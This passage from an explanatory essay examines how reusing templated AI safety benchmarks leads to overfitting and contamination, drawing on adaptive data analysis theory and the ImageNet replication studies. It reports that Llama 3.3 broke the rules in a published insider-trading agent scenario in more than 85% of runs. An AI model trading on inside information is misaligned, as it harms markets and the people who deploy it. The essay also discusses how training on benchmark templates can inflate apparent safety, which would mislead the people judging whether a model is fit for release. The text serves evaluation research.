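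Their proof uses a dataset with a few distinct elements, each repeated many times. If 1,000 items consist of 50 elements repeated 20 times, the analyst can identify the elements and overcome the noise after about 50², or 2,500, questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 1,000 independent items, this would take about 1,000², or a million. The template count therefore replaces the item count here too, and squaring makes the difference larger.

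The analyst in this proof sets out to break the test and even chooses the distribution of the data, which no ordinary developer would do. For independent data, according to *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026), answering more than about n² questions remains hard even when someone else picks the distribution. For dependent data, Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, show that differential privacy still prevents overfitting if the dependence is limited in a particular way, and give an example showing that their result is tight.

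### Training on published templates

A developer who trains on a benchmark's prompts can overfit to them without seeing any scores. The model then depends directly on the sample, as the filter with a memorised block list did, and correcting for the number of submissions can't restore the guarantee. This can happen by accident, since developers collect training data from the web, where many benchmarks are public.

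*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that scores on general benchmarks reflect a mixture of memorised questions, generalisation and reliance on surface wording. It recommends testing with withheld and reworded questions. Rewording questions in a templated benchmark helps only if the new versions depart from the template.

With safety prompts, a tester can't assume that contamination always makes a model look safer, because it may do the opposite. One test used 200 rewordings of a published scenario in which an AI agent is under pressure to trade on inside information. Llama 3.3 broke the rules in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Exposure to the published scenario during training may explain the difference. But length may also be part of the cause, because some newer models also did badly on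 other versions about as long as the published one.

Withholding data prevents this kind of contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that evaluates models on datasets their developers can't see. For templated prompts, the organisers would have to withhold whole templates. Zhang and colleagues propose rerunning their selection with new models and attack methods whenever a benchmark becomes outdated. The new prompts would still be related to the published ones if the builders started from the same 200 goals.

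### Has reuse done much harm in practice?

Machine-learning researchers have reused popular test sets for years, and the resulting overfitting seems much smaller than the theory allows. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, closely following the original procedures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results: accuracy generally fell on the new images, but overfitting from repeated use was small or absent. Models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. Blum and Hardt likewise found little overfitting in a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items.

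Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Mania and colleagues propose that models make similar mistakes. Among 66 ImageNet models, they found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If two models nearly always agree, their observed error rates are too high or too low together, so choosing between them adds little error. Taking this similarity into account let them guarantee accurate results for about four times as many models.

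This evidence is reassuring for large image benchmarks but applies only partly to templated safety suites. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, which Mania and colleagues treat as independent. With the plain union bound alone, developers can test more than 250,000 models on it with a margin of one percentage point, provided that they fix the models in advance. If someone submitted 100 sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test of that size and combined the better ones, the observed error rate would be about one point too low, whereas the same procedure produced a gap of 30 points with 50 templates.

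Similarity between models also can't eliminate the margin of error. If 100 models were identical, comparing them would add no error, and the margin would fall from 0.29 to 0.19, the margin for a single model. It couldn't fall further, because all 100 would share the error from the choice of templates.

Developers also use safety prompts differently from ImageNet's test images. ImageNet has a separate training set, and researchers mostly use the test images to compare finished models. A safety team that finds a successful jailbreak has good reason to train against it. The patched model may then differ from other models on exactly the templates in the benchmark, and the argument from similarity depends on the models agreeing on those templates.

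The models kept their order on the new images but were less accurate, even though Recht and colleagues tried to repeat the original process. This matters for safety tests because the order is enough for choosing the safest of several models, but not for deciding whether a model's failure rate is low enough for release.

The best check would be to repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment on a safety suite, having the same builders write new templates and comparing failure rates on the old and new ones. This would require many templates, because even with 50 old and 50 new templates of 20 variants each, a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A model that had learned the old templates well enough to halve its failure rate on them would probably go undetected.
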